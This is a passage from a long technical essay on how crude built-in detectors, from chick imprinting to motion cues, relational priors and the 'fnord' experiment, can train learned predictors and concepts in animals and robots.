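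The learning also seems to depend on a particular brain region. According to McCabe, chicks do not imprint if researchers first remove a small region of the forebrain on both sides. In another experiment, researchers stimulated that region with 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses per second for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the same rate. Stimulating two other visual areas did not have this effect.

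Byrnes's fixed three-hour window fits chickens less well. According to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, chicks imprint 24 to 48 hours after hatching, but the window can stay open for a few more days if no suitable object appears. Imprinting itself helps close the window, which is why many researchers now prefer the term "sensitive period". *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* links the start of this period to a rapid flow of thyroid hormone into the brain. Closing the window after successful learning is safer than closing it at a set time, because an animal that hasn't yet met a suitable object can still train its predictor.

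Chicks may also have more than one proxy. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (2018), Miura, Aoki and colleagues trained chicks on a rotating red toy, then tested them with moving points of light. Imprinting on an object like the toy also brings out a preference for points that move like a walking chicken, although the toy doesn't move that way. This can happen only in the first few days of life. A chick that first imprints on the wrong object may therefore still be drawn towards real hens.

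### Why the learner can outdo the detector

A predictor trained entirely by a poor detector can become more accurate than the detector, provided the detector's errors are unrelated to anything in the context.

Suppose the detector fires on 70 per cent of true cases and on 5 per cent of others, whatever else is true of them. Take all the moments that share a particular context, and let *p* be the proportion that are true cases. The detector fires on 70 per cent of that proportion and on 5 per cent of the rest. A predictor that keeps its average squared error as small as possible will learn the average label, which is

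score = 0.7*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.65*p*.

The score rises steadily with *p*, from 0.05 when a true case is impossible to 0.70 when it is certain, so the predictor ranks situations in the right order even though its training labels contained errors. A fixed circuit that should react when a true case is more likely than not, above *p* = 0.5, needs a threshold score of 0.375. If an engineer left the threshold at 0.5, the circuit would react only when the probability was above 69 per cent.

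Suppose that 100 of 1,000 moments are true cases, and that the context always contains enough information to tell which moments those are. The detector catches 70 true cases, misses 30 and raises 45 false alarms. The trained predictor gives a score of 0.70 to all 100 true cases and 0.05 to the other 900, so a threshold of 0.375 separates the two groups without error. This works because the detector's errors were scattered at random over the contexts and averaged out.

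Learning from the detector's labels takes more data than learning from perfect ones. For contexts in which *p* is about 0.5, the predictor needs about 2.2 times as many examples to estimate *p* equally well. This number grows quickly as the detector gets worse. If the detector fired on 30 per cent of true cases and 25 per cent of others, the predictor would still end up with the right ranking, but it would need about 320 times as many examples as with perfect labels.

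Low thresholds also require a lot of data. If a robot should react whenever *p* is above 1 per cent, the cut with the better detector is at a score of 0.0565, while completely safe situations get a score of 0.05. The predictor would need about 4,500 similar moments just to bring the standard error of its estimate down to half the difference between those scores.

### When the errors cluster on boots

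A real detector's mistakes aren't random, because the same input always produces the same mistake. If the predictor's context included the raw image at the moment the detector fired, a flexible enough predictor could learn to copy the detector, including its mistakes. Predicting in advance helps prevent this, because the pattern that sets off the detector hasn't appeared yet. Limiting the context to high-level signals such as "hen" or "shelf" also helps, because the predictor can't easily reconstruct the detector's calculation from them.

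Neither precaution helps when the detector's mistakes are concentrated on something the learner can recognise. Suppose one in 14 of the things around the chick that aren't its mother is a boot, and the detector fires on 70 per cent of encounters with boots but never on anything else except the mother. It still fires on 70 per cent of encounters with the mother and 5 per cent of encounters with other things, as before. But the predictor now learns a score of 0.70 for both the mother and boots, and zero for everything else. The learned concept therefore includes boots, and more training only reinforces the mistake. The formula would convert the boots' score into a probability of 1.

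This can happen even if the detector responds to boots less often than to hens. With the threshold at 0.375, the predictor will accept any recognisable class of objects that sets off the detector more than 37.5 per cent of the time. An engineer therefore needs to know which objects a detector misclassifies, as well as how often it makes mistakes.

Cannell raised a related doubt about his own proposal. He imagined training a cat recogniser on a collection of images, 20 per cent of them cats, labelled by a crude cat detector. He suspected the labels alone would not be enough, but the brain's general model of what things look like might help. The learner would accept a new image only if it scored highly and closely resembled the examples from the critical period. It could then reject dogs and stuffed animals that the detector would have mistaken for cats, as long as none had appeared during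 training.

This is probably closer to what the chick does than averaging out random errors. The chick's detector would accept a boot, but a chick raised with a hen can later ignore boots because only the hen set off the detector during the critical period. The learned concept's precision therefore comes largely from the chick's surroundings. If a hen and a boot were both present during that period, similarity to past examples would not exclude the boot. A second detector could exclude it by responding to hens but not boots, perhaps by their calls or their walk.

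### Freezing the link or updating it for life

After the critical period, the designer can freeze the predictor's weights or let it keep learning. Freezing protects a good link from misleading later training. Among the chicks McCabe describes, those that met the second object the day after training lost some of their preference for the first. Longer training had made the link harder to disturb. Chicks that had trained for an hour lost less of their preference than those that had trained for 15 minutes, even though both groups had shown about the same preference beforehand.

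In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers the same choice for the desires of a future AI system. The longer a system learns from a fixed signal, the more closely its desires will match that signal, including the signal's mistakes. If learning stops early, the result depends on what the system happened to experience first, which he considers a minor problem. He thinks the major problem is that concepts are bundles of associations that shift as the system learns more, so a desire attached to a concept is unstable. He offers no neat solution, and no experiment supports his argument.

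A frozen link would also stop working if further training moved the concept to other units in the network. A well-trained chick's preference can last until early adulthood, so either its visual code stays fairly stable or something keeps updating the link.

A predictor that updates for life can also unlearn a danger because the robot keeps escaping it. Suppose the predictor gives a certain danger a score of 0.7, and the robot backs away in time, so the detector stays silent. If the predictor counts that silence as a label of 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1, each escape multiplies the score by 0.9. After six escapes the score is 0.372, just below the cutoff, and the robot stops backing away. Byrnes's default mode prevents this by using the predictor's output as its own label when the detector is silent, so silence produces no error. The same mechanism lets a groundless fear survive thousands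 of harmless encounters.

Byrnes describes a third possibility, in which the learned response is always active but learns only while the relevant detector is firing. He thinks this is partly why people keep caring about absent friends. If this rule were applied literally to a danger detector, the predictor would get only positive examples and could fit them all by predicting danger everywhere. The predictor also needs a reliable source of negative examples, such as an override when the robot has watched a situation closely for a long time and nothing has happened.

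### Training the home robot

The manufacturer can run the procedure in a test kitchen before it ships the robot. It first lets the robot's network learn for some weeks by predicting the robot's camera images, because a predictor can't attach a reaction to a concept the network hasn't learned yet. It then connects a predictor between the network and the circuit that backs the robot away. The predictor uses the activity of the network's higher layers as its context and gets its label from the high-energy detector.

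The orienting reflex needs some changes because a robot that turns towards a crash sees only the broken pieces, whereas a spider is still there when you turn to look at it. The relevant activity is from a few seconds earlier, when the pot was still on the shelf, so the robot has to store the last several seconds of activity and use that as the context. If the network was planning a route to the charger during those seconds, the software should set the learning rate to zero for that crash, as Byrnes does for daydreams.

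Staff then push pots off shelves, slam doors and jump off chairs. Slamming doors set off the microphone nearly every time, and the network can easily recognise a door about to slam, so the robot will learn to back away from it. The manufacturer could set the detector to count an event as a crash only when there is a jolt in the base as well as a loud noise. That would exclude most of the doors but not the people jumping off chairs. The detector's misses can also follow a pattern. It overlooks pots that land in laundry, so the predictor learns that a pot above a laundry basket is safe, even though the pot could hit a cat sleeping there.

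Warning the robot in time is harder. A pot takes about 0.55 seconds to fall 1.5 metres, and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to get out of the way. To give an earlier warning, the predictor has to learn backwards along the chain of events, using its prediction for each event as the label for the event before it. Suppose there are no false alarms, the detector catches 70 per cent of landings, a wobbling pot falls half the time, and a pot that sticks out over the edge starts to wobble in one case out of 20. The scores are 0.70 for a pot in mid-air, 0.35 for a wobbling pot and 0.0175 for one that only sticks out. With the threshold at 0.375, the robot reacts only to the pot in mid-air.

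The manufacturer could set several score thresholds, each with a different reaction. A high score could make the robot jump back, a moderate one could make it stop, and a very low one could make it choose a route a little further from the shelf. The manufacturer could also make the predictor learn more from a missed crash than from a false alarm, which would raise all the scores. Either way, the predictor has to distinguish a score of 0.0175 from zero, which takes thousands of staged examples. A family that drops one heavy pot a month would take centuries to supply that many, which is a strong reason to hold the critical period in the factory.

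When the robot moves into a home, its network keeps learning and its concepts may shift. An engineer can correct for this in a way that evolution probably couldn't, by having the robot keep the recordings from the test kitchen, replay them through the updated network each night, and refit the predictor to the original labels. The predictor then stays linked to "about to fall" as the concept shifts, and nothing that happens in the house can undo that link. The two detectors can stay wired directly to the circuit, so a pot that the predictor misses still sets off the looming alarm if it falls towards the camera. But the recordings contain only what the staff thought of dropping, and a flowerpot on a windy balcony may look different from a pan on a kitchen shelf.

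## Experiments in which built-in cues taught machines concepts

In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) used a simple motion cue to teach a computer to find human hands in unlabelled video. Hands are hard to learn from such video because they constantly change shape and take up little of the picture. Harari's doctoral thesis, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2012), describes the same experiments in more detail and gives a count of the cue's mistakes.

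### The mover cue

The cue is a "mover" event, in which a moving region reaches a still one and leaves it changed. A hand that picks up a toy bear, for example, leaves bare table behind. The program divides each video frame into cells 30 pixels square and reports a mover when four things happen in the same cell:

1. The cell stays stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion flows into the cell and then out of it within one second.
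3. The cell becomes stable again for at least two seconds.
4. The cell now looks different from before.

A ball that rolls across the table meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because the table looks the same once the ball has gone. The program only needs to detect the motion of individual pixels and compare the cell before and after. It doesn't have to find an object's outline, and the rule contains no description of a hand.

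Harari tested the detector on 15 minutes of video in which people picked up or put down objects 128 times. It caught 116 of these actions but also made 124 false reports, slightly more than half of its total. Of the false reports, 73 were on the person's body and 44 were on objects moving by themselves. Many of those objects had hit and moved something else, so they were movers, though not hands.

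The program then tracked each detected region for up to two seconds to collect more views of it. Only 52 per cent of the tracks began with a hand, but those tracks supplied 67 per cent of the images. They yielded about 56 images each, compared with 30 for the other tracks, probably because the program dropped any region that stopped moving.

Ullman and colleagues compared movers with other possible cues for hands by counting how many of the 2,500 image patches selected with each cue showed a hand. Harari's thesis adds *space-time interest points* to the comparison. These are corner-like points where the image changes sharply in both space and time.

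| Cue | Patches that showed a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Space-time interest points | 38.1% |
| Fast motion of any kind | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain some object | 0.2% |

The interest points did much better than the cues in the article, so the advantage of movers is smaller than the article alone suggests. The interest points tend to land on the tips of fast-moving limbs and, like movers, are a fixed computation on raw video.

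### Learning more than the cue could detect

Ullman and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 2,500 patches from mover events as examples of hands and 2,500 from the surrounding areas as examples of everything else. At a very strict threshold, the classifier found only 2 per cent of the hands in new videos, but 97 per cent of its detections were correct.

The classifier's most confident judgments were therefore much more accurate than its training labels, about a third of which were wrong. This fits the earlier calculation about scattered errors, since hands holding objects look fairly alike, while the mislabeled patches showed many different things. But the classifier had learned to recognize little beyond grasping hands, because those were the hands that triggered the cue.

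To find other hands, the program used two classifiers that trained each other. One classified an image patch by its appearance, while the other followed chains of visual features from the face through the shoulder and arm to the likely position of a hand. If the arm was in a familiar position, the second classifier could find a hand whose shape was new, which gave the first a new shape to learn. The first could then recognise that shape on an arm in an unfamiliar position. The program repeated this three times, training on the most confident 2, 10 and then 20 per cent of the previous detections.

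Harari measured how much of the area where hands appeared the program detected when 90 per cent of its detections were correct. This rose from 22 per cent at the start to 55 per cent after one round and 81 per cent after three. Without either tracking or the body-based classifier, only the first round brought a significant improvement. With both, the final detector performed almost as well as one that used the same methods but learned from hands labelled by people.

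The comparison with labelled training used eight videos. The program learned from seven and was tested on the eighth. The videos shared four actors and two backgrounds, so the person in the test video had usually appeared in training too. The comparison therefore measured performance on new hand positions more than on new people.

Ullman and colleagues also trained a classifier on a person's view of their own hands, a view infants have every day. They placed a camera near an adult's head and collected image patches with a lot of movement. At the threshold where the mover-trained classifier was 97 per cent correct on freely moving hands, the classifier trained on own-hand views was about 15 per cent correct. On hands handling objects, its precision never reached 5 per cent. The classifiers seem to have needed examples of hands seen from an observer's viewpoint.

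### Learning where someone is looking

The same cue provided labels for gaze direction, because people usually look at an object just before they touch it. When the program detected a mover, it went back to the start of the event, found the person's face and labeled the face image with the direction from the face to the cell where the event occurred. Byrnes's short-term predictor similarly pairs a label with what the agent perceived slightly earlier.

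To judge a new face, the program found the ten most similar faces in its training set and took a weighted average of their gaze directions. Each of the eight videos showed a different person, so the program was tested on new people. In the version Harari reports, 71 per cent of the program's answers were within 20 degrees of the correct direction. Two human observers shown the same small, blurry images scored 70 and 81 per cent. Guessing according to the distribution of directions in the training data would have scored 34 per cent.

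The correct gaze direction was defined by the object the person touched, so the score is slightly inaccurate for cases where the person was looking elsewhere. The program also estimated the direction only within the flat image, not how far into the room the person was looking.

### How much the mover experiments relied on

The cue replaced labels for hands and gaze, but other parts of the system had a good deal of knowledge built in. The program found faces with an existing detector that other researchers had trained on labelled examples. Engineers had also designed the visual features that the classifiers used. The experiment had no equivalent of the home robot's large network, which has to learn its own features.

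Ullman and colleagues conclude that concepts such as "hand" don't emerge automatically from general learning methods without a specific cue. The methods they tested date from 2002 to 2010, and none was a modern deep network. Their evidence that the cue is useful is stronger than their evidence that one is necessary.

The videos all came from a stationary camera. The home robot could run the same rule while parked, but when it drove, every cell in its view would change and the rule would have nothing stable to compare.

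Whether infants learn this way is a separate question. Infants are sensitive to one object causing another to move, but Ullman and colleagues leave open whether that sensitivity is innate or learned very early. They suggest a test in which young monkeys repeatedly watch a mechanical device that consistently moves objects. With enough exposure, brain regions that respond to hands might come to represent the device, much as a gosling can imprint on a boot.

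### Reflexes that train earlier reactions

The mover cue taught the program only to recognise something. Other research used built-in reflexes to train reactions. In 1992, Paul Verschure, Ben Kröse and Rolf Pfeifer described a simulated robot whose collision sensors triggered a fixed reflex to back away and turn. Its range finder measured the distance to nearby surfaces but at first had no useful effect on its movements.

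They called the design Distributed Adaptive Control. The robot learned by a *Hebbian* rule, which strengthens the connection between two units when both are active. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in weight = learning rate × activity of the range unit × activity of the collision unit.

After several collisions, the range finder's readings near an obstacle could trigger the turn by themselves, so the robot steered away before it hit anything. A robot with only the reflex would have kept colliding. Unlike the rule in Byrnes's predictor, the robot's learning rule has no error term, so it also needs a way to weaken connections, which would otherwise grow with every collision.

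The robot had learned to use a distance reading in place of a contact signal, which is much simpler than learning that a pot is badly balanced. Its reactions also changed what it could learn next. A robot that turns away early no longer gets the views from just before a crash, so its later training data differ from those of a robot that keeps crashing. Verschure and two colleagues studied this effect in real and simulated robots in 2003.

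Later versions added more layers. *Distributed Adaptive Control* (2020) proposes this design for a robotic recycling plant, where one reflex would stop a robot when a person came close to its path. An adaptive layer would learn to respond to other relevant stimuli, and a contextual layer above it would learn from the results of actions. The paper doesn't test whether the stop reflex can teach a robot what a person is.

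*Sign and Relevance Learning* (2021) uses a reflex more directly to produce training signals. Its robot follows a path, and a fixed control loop corrects the steering when a bend pushes the robot off course. The size of the deviation is the error signal that trains a second loop to steer in advance. When the learned loop steers well, the deviation stays at zero and leaves no error to correct, so success doesn't weaken the learned reaction, although it can with a danger detector.

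A built-in reflex can also help by giving an untrained agent something sensible to do. *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018) describes simulated agents that are drawn to rewards and avoid collisions before they learn anything. Over repeated rounds of a game, a second layer learns when to inhibit these reactions. The reflexes shape the experience the agents learn from but don't label any of it.

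### Learned predictions with a fixed response

In 2014, the reinforcement-learning researchers Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton separated the learned part of a reaction from the fixed part more cleanly. Their robot learned to predict a signal, and the prediction triggered a response they had programmed in advance. In one experiment, the robot switched off its motors when it predicted that they would soon draw too much current. In another, it began to move when it predicted that a person was about to ask it to.

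Each experiment compared the predictive robot with one that reacted only after the event. The predictive robot spent less time with excessive current in its motors and seemed to respond to people's requests sooner. These benefits appeared within two and a half minutes of learning.

A prediction of this kind usually takes the form of a discounted sum,

*x*₁ + γ*x*₂ + γ²*x*₃ + …,

where *x*₁ is the signal's value at the next time step, *x*₂ its value one step later, and γ is a number between zero and one that gives less weight to later values. Suppose a robot takes ten readings a second, γ is 0.9, and the signal will be 1 for a single step and zero otherwise. An accurate prediction is 0.66 when the event is half a second away and 0.14 when it is two seconds away. With a threshold of 0.5, the fixed response would begin 0.7 seconds before the event.

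Modayil and Sutton modelled the design on Pavlov's conditioning experiments. An animal that learns to predict food starts to salivate even if salivating does nothing to bring the food. The robot likewise did not search for the action that earned the most reward. An engineer who wants a predictable reaction may prefer this design, since learning can change when the motors switch off but can't replace switching off with another action. The engineer still has to choose a suitable response, because the learner can't improve a poor one.

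In both experiments, the robot learned to predict signals it could already measure. The results show that a learned prediction can trigger a useful fixed response. The home robot needs this, but it also needs a prediction trained on a crude signal, such as a crash, to pick out the right abstract concept, and neither experiment shows that it would.

### Built-in cost functions

Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording placed results like these in a wider theory of the brain in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016). They proposed that the brain learns by reducing many *cost functions*, which are formulas for how badly a learner is doing. In their theory, these functions differ between brain areas and change as an animal develops, and the brain optimises them within an architecture that evolution has already adapted to particular problems.

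On this view, the genome can supply a crude cue for hands and a cost function that penalizes the brain for failing to predict it. Once the brain has learned about hands, it can use that knowledge to help define the cost function for learning something harder, such as understanding what another person is trying to do. A few built-in cues, each active at the right stage of development, could therefore lead to a much longer series of learned concepts.

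This is a much wider use of a detector than in the robot's test kitchen, where the high-energy detector trained one connection to one reaction. Marblestone and his co-authors consider cues that shape much of what a brain learns. Wider use also makes early mistakes more serious. If the first cue leads a learner to confuse hands with sleeves, anything it later learns from its hand detector may contain the same confusion.

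The mover experiments support only part of the theory. The appearance and body-based classifiers trained each other, so learned knowledge did produce further training signals. But the program took its labels for learning about gaze directly from mover events and the ready-made face detector, not from its new hand detector. The experiments therefore show that one cue can teach two abilities, but they don't test whether the first learned ability can teach the second.

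### Teaching one concept before another

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested whether an early concept helps with a later one. They used picture sequences in which an actor moves to one of two objects and the objects then swap places. The network had to predict whether the actor would next go left or right. A person or animal should go to the same object as before, while a suitcase or book should move to the same place.

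One version of the network received an extra label that marked each actor as animate or inanimate, without any explanation of what the label meant. The other had to learn everything from the sequences. With 320 training examples, the version with the label reached perfect accuracy within 100 passes through the data. The version without it reached about 80 per cent after 1,000 passes, and 87 per cent with four times as many examples. On a harder test with new actors, the version with the label scored 100 per cent and the other scored 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

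The label made the task much easier, because it indicated which of two rules applied. A later experiment made the comparison fairer by giving both versions two extra pictures that showed whether the actor could move by itself. The first version learned to classify actors from those pictures before it learned to predict where the actors would go, and again came close to perfect accuracy. The other version learned the whole task at once and scored about 60 per cent with 640 examples and 85 per cent with the largest set.

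A simple built-in rule could detect that an actor moves by itself by comparing its position in the two pictures. Treger and Ullman instead trained a network to make this judgment, and their pictures contained only a few neat icons. The experiment shows that learning the task in the right order helps, but it leaves open whether a noisy detector running on real video would supply a good enough first concept.

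They also gave a similar task to 200 adults and eight vision-language models, large networks trained on both images and text. In these videos, a pendulum pushed the inanimate objects. Each score is the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Animate actors | Inanimate actors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
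| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |

The models distinguished animate from inanimate actors 98 per cent of the time on average, but five of the eight scored between 35 and 53 per cent when predicting what the animate actors would do. Treger and Ullman take this as a sign that the models often fail to connect the concept with its consequences.

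The scores can also be read more favourably. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the actor would follow its object in 37 per cent of cases when the actor was animate, but in only 6 per cent when it was inanimate. It predicted repeated paths too often, but it clearly distinguished the two kinds of actor. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as people on both tasks. General training on very large amounts of data can apparently teach this distinction without a special early stage, although it takes far more data than an infant receives.

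### Recent work on robots and large models

Other recent studies use built-in or early tendencies, but not to teach a concept. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, from 2026, trained networks on what 38 toddlers saw. The networks learned to give similar representations to views that occurred close together in time. They recognised objects better when the training images followed the toddlers' actual eye movements than when the eye movements were random or absent. Where a learner looks affects how well it learns, which supports Byrnes's emphasis on the orienting reflex. But the toddlers' gaze reflected what they had already learned, and the study found a similar benefit with adults' gaze, so the result can't be credited to an innate cue.

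Robotics engineers still use reflexes mostly to protect the machine. *ReflexArc* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that pulls away when something touches it. In earlier designs, the reflex either took over from the main controller or ran on a robot with no learned whole-body controller. A humanoid can't easily hand control to the reflex, because it needs its learned controller to stay balanced while it pulls away. *ReflexArc* keeps the reflex and the learned controller active on the same joints and deals with the interference between them. The reflex changes the robot's movement at that moment, but the robot doesn't use it as a label to learn what touched it.

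None of these experiments uses a fixed detector to teach a concept to a large modern model, and Treger and Ullman say it is an open question whether the benefits they found would carry over to one. A direct test could train one copy of a video model with the mover signal as an extra target and another on the same videos without it. A third copy could receive the signal at randomly shifted times, to check whether any benefit depends on the signal matching events in the video. A model trained on enough video probably already represents hands. If so, the detector would only have to pick out that representation, as in Cannell's proxy matching, which might take far fewer examples than Ullman and colleagues needed to build a hand detector from the cue.

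## Building in a concept when the sensors are unknown

The looming formula works only if the camera's pixels arrive in their proper places, and the noise detector works only on a microphone's signal. A company could write neither if it sold the robot's control module separately, for bodies whose sensors other firms had yet to design. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) ask how a designer could still build in a response to a particular pattern without knowing how that pattern will reach the sensors. The title is their name for this question.

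Pickett and colleagues use the example of a beaver that people had raised indoors since infancy. It built a dam inside the house from household items, although nobody had taught it how. A circuit from particular visual signals to particular movements could explain this, but it would presumably stop working if someone rerouted the beaver's optic nerve to the part of the brain that handles hearing. The learning parts of a brain may cope better, since some evidence suggests that a newborn ferret's auditory cortex can learn to see when it receives visual input. Pickett and colleagues want a machine to have both the instinct and the flexibility. They imagine a module that gives any robot a drive to pick up rubbish, whatever sensors it has.

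A *relational prior* is a proposed answer to Turner's problem of information inaccessibility. It is built-in knowledge of how concepts relate to one another, but not of how any of them looks or sounds.

### The fnord test

The experiment poses the problem as a reading task. A network receives a long stream of pictures, each standing for one letter of English text, and has to respond whenever five in a row spell "fnord". The word comes from a trilogy of novels whose characters innately fear it, and it is so rare that it may never appear during training. The network gets no information about which letter a picture shows, or even whether two pictures show the same letter.

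In the main version, the pictures were handwritten letters of 784 pixels each, with capitals and small letters mixed. The researchers scrambled the pixels in the same way for every picture, so the network could not rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. Another version replaced the letters with 26 kinds of photograph, such as apples for *a*, beds for *f* and buses for *n*. The network trained on about two million letters of Wikipedia text, with the spaces and punctuation removed.

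Sorting the pictures by appearance does not separate them into the 26 letters, because a handwritten *a* can look more like an *o* than a crossed *z* looks like an uncrossed one. Pickett and colleagues tried a standard clustering method on the handwriting and then matched its clusters to letters in the best possible way. Only 29 per cent of the pictures ended up under the right letter, compared with 12 per cent if every picture were called an *e*. If the network could sort the pictures first, the rest would be an ordinary substitution cipher. Instead, it has to work out which pictures belong together at the same time as it works out which letters they are.

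### Why pairs of letters succeed where single letters fail

Suppose a language has three letters, T, H and L, and all its texts repeat TTHL, so half of the letters are T, a quarter are H and a quarter are L. The network receives shapes instead of letters, in the order square, square, circle, triangle.

A designer who builds in only these frequencies gives the network very little information. Even if the network already grouped all squares together, the frequencies would be enough to identify squares as T but not to determine whether circles are H or L. Without that grouping, the network could match the frequencies exactly and still get every label wrong. For example, if half of the squares are small, it could label all the circles and triangles T, the small squares H and the large squares L.

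Pairs of letters remove the ambiguity. In this language, T comes only before T or H, H only before L, and L only before T. Only squares and circles directly follow squares, so circles must be H and triangles L. Labelling squares by size would produce pairs such as HH, which never occur.

Pair frequencies would not be enough to tell letters apart in every language. If the texts repeated THTL, H and L would both always appear between two Ts, and swapping them would leave the pair frequencies unchanged. English is less symmetrical. The letters *l* and *h* each make up about 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia text, so their individual frequencies can't separate them, but pair frequencies can, because *h* follows *t* about 14 per cent of the time and *l* rarely does.

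### How the network learns from the table

The built-in knowledge is a fixed table of 676 numbers, which give the probability of each letter following any given letter. Only the *encoder* learns. It is a small network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 26 outputs, and it starts from random weights. Each output is assigned to a particular letter from the start, and the sixth is for *f*. A designer can therefore connect a fixed circuit to the sixth output before training, and training then has to make that output respond to pictures of *f*.

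Let *e*(*i*, *j*) be the encoder's probability that picture *i* shows letter *j*. The table provides a separate prediction for the same picture from the one before it:

*d*(*i*, *y*) = Σₓ *e*(*i* − 1, *x*) · *P*(*y* follows *x*).

If the encoder gives the previous picture a 90 per cent chance of being *t* and a 10 per cent chance of being *l*, for example, the prediction is nine parts what usually follows *t* and one part what usually follows *l*. For a batch of *N* pictures, the loss that training reduces is

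loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ *d*(*i*, *j*) · *e*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ *e*(*k*, *j*) ].

The part in square brackets is the chance of winning a game in which a player has to pick picture *i* out of the batch, knowing only the table's prediction for it. The player first draws a letter from that prediction, getting *j* with probability *d*(*i*, *j*). They then draw a picture from the batch, with chances proportional to the probability the encoder gives each picture of being *j*. The chance of drawing picture *i* is therefore *e*(*i*, *j*) divided by the total of that probability over the batch. Adding up the product of these two chances over all the letters gives the chance of success. The loss is an average over all the pictures, and the logarithm makes a picture add a lot to it when the chance of success is close to zero.

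Dividing by the batch total stops the encoder from ignoring the pictures. If it gave every picture the same answer, each would be equally likely at the second draw, and the chance of success would be 1/*N*. In the toy language with a batch of 100 pictures, that gives a loss of log 100, or about 4.6. With the correct labels, the chance of success is 1 in 100 for a T that follows a T, 2 in 100 for an H, 4 in 100 for an L and 2 in 100 for a T that follows an L. The loss drops to log 50, or about 3.9. An encoder that confidently swapped H and L would have no chance of success on some pictures, and its loss would be infinite.

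The correct labels also give a low loss in the real experiment, but training rarely finds them. Most runs settled on a wrong assignment that no small change could improve. Pickett and colleagues trained 64 encoders from different random weights and kept the one with the lowest loss on the training pictures, which can be measured without labels. This took about three hours on a graphics processor, which they consider far too long for such simple pictures. In the photograph version, the best encoder first learned *e*, the most common letter, and then *a*. It learned *h* much earlier than *o*, although *o* is about twice as common, perhaps because *th* is a common pair. Teaching the letters in order of frequency did not reliably keep individual runs from getting stuck.

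The fnord detector does not learn. It adds the logarithms of the encoder's probabilities that the five pictures are *f*, *n*, *o*, *r* and *d*, and fires if the sum is above a threshold. Another built-in fact, the proportion of strings that are fnord, determines the threshold. Half of the 20,000 test strings were fnord, so the threshold was set so that about half of the strings scored above it. A designer could hardly have chosen this number beforehand, since it came to a probability of about one in a thousand per letter for the handwriting and one in a hundred million for the photographs.

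### How well it worked

Pickett and colleagues compared the matching loss with a simpler one that only penalises differences between the table's predictions and the encoder's. They also tested versions given only the frequencies of single letters. Besides fnord, they tried 2,000 other trigger strings of 2 to 11 letters, half of them random. These are the percentages of test strings each version classified correctly (guessing would score 50).

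| Built-in knowledge and loss | Handwriting, fnord | Handwriting, other triggers | Photographs, fnord | Photographs, other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, matching loss | 99.88 | 99.09 | 85.49 | 83.73 |
| Pairs, simpler loss | 98.18 | 97.71 | 81.90 | 77.41 |
| Single letters, matching loss | 64.12 | 56.41 | 56.08 | 53.51 |
| Single letters, simpler loss | 69.08 | 61.40 | 47.47 | 49.16 |

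The choice of loss mattered much less than the choice between pairs and single letters. The best encoder identified 82.14 per cent of individual handwritten letters correctly, almost matching the 82.26 per cent achieved by an identical network trained with labels. The single-letter versions scored about 4.4 per cent, barely above the 3.85 per cent expected from guessing.

Photographs were harder to identify. The encoder trained without labels identified 23.80 per cent of them according to the paper's table, or 23.08 per cent according to its text. The same network trained with labels identified only 33.36 per cent, so much of the difficulty came from its small size and the few hundred training photographs of each kind. The encoder trained without labels could still detect fnord fairly well because most five-letter strings differ from fnord in several places, and weak evidence from each picture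 adds up. Longer triggers were generally easier to detect than shorter ones, which fits this explanation.

Nain and Pickett (2024), in *Building Innate Knowledge into Modality-Agnostic AI Systems*, call their result an existence proof, which seems fair. The method is less new than the paper suggests when it says the problem seems to lack solutions in the literature. Liu, Chen and Deng (2017), in *Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics*, trained a classifier without labels by using knowledge of which outputs tend to follow one another. Its error rate was about twice that of a classifier trained with labels. *From Caesar Cipher to Unsupervised Learning* (2019) treated the same task as a kind of code-breaking. Nain and Pickett cite neither paper, though their use of the idea to build in an instinct appears to be their own.

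### What the experiment took for granted

The table and the training text both came from English Wikipedia, so the built-in statistics were almost exactly right. Pickett and colleagues did not test the method on other kinds of English or on other languages. The home robot's equivalent of the table might record that a crash usually follows a fall. In a house where doors slam several times a day and pots almost never drop, most crashes would follow a swinging door, and the robot could attach its "falling" output to swinging doors.

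The results depend on the known trigger rate. The threshold let through about as many strings as there were real triggers, so misses and false alarms were about equally common, at 0.12 per cent each for handwriting. If only one string in a million were fnord, the same threshold would produce about 1,200 false alarms for every real one. The experiment does not show how many real ones a stricter threshold would miss. A threshold set in this way also lets through the expected number of events even when none of them are real. A robot that expected one falling pot a month would pick out the most suspicious moment of every month, even in a house where nothing fell.

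The alphabet was small, and the designer knew how many letters it had. A similar table for 30,000 words would need 900 million entries. Each input also contained exactly one letter, whereas a camera image of a kitchen contains dozens of objects with no marked boundaries between them.

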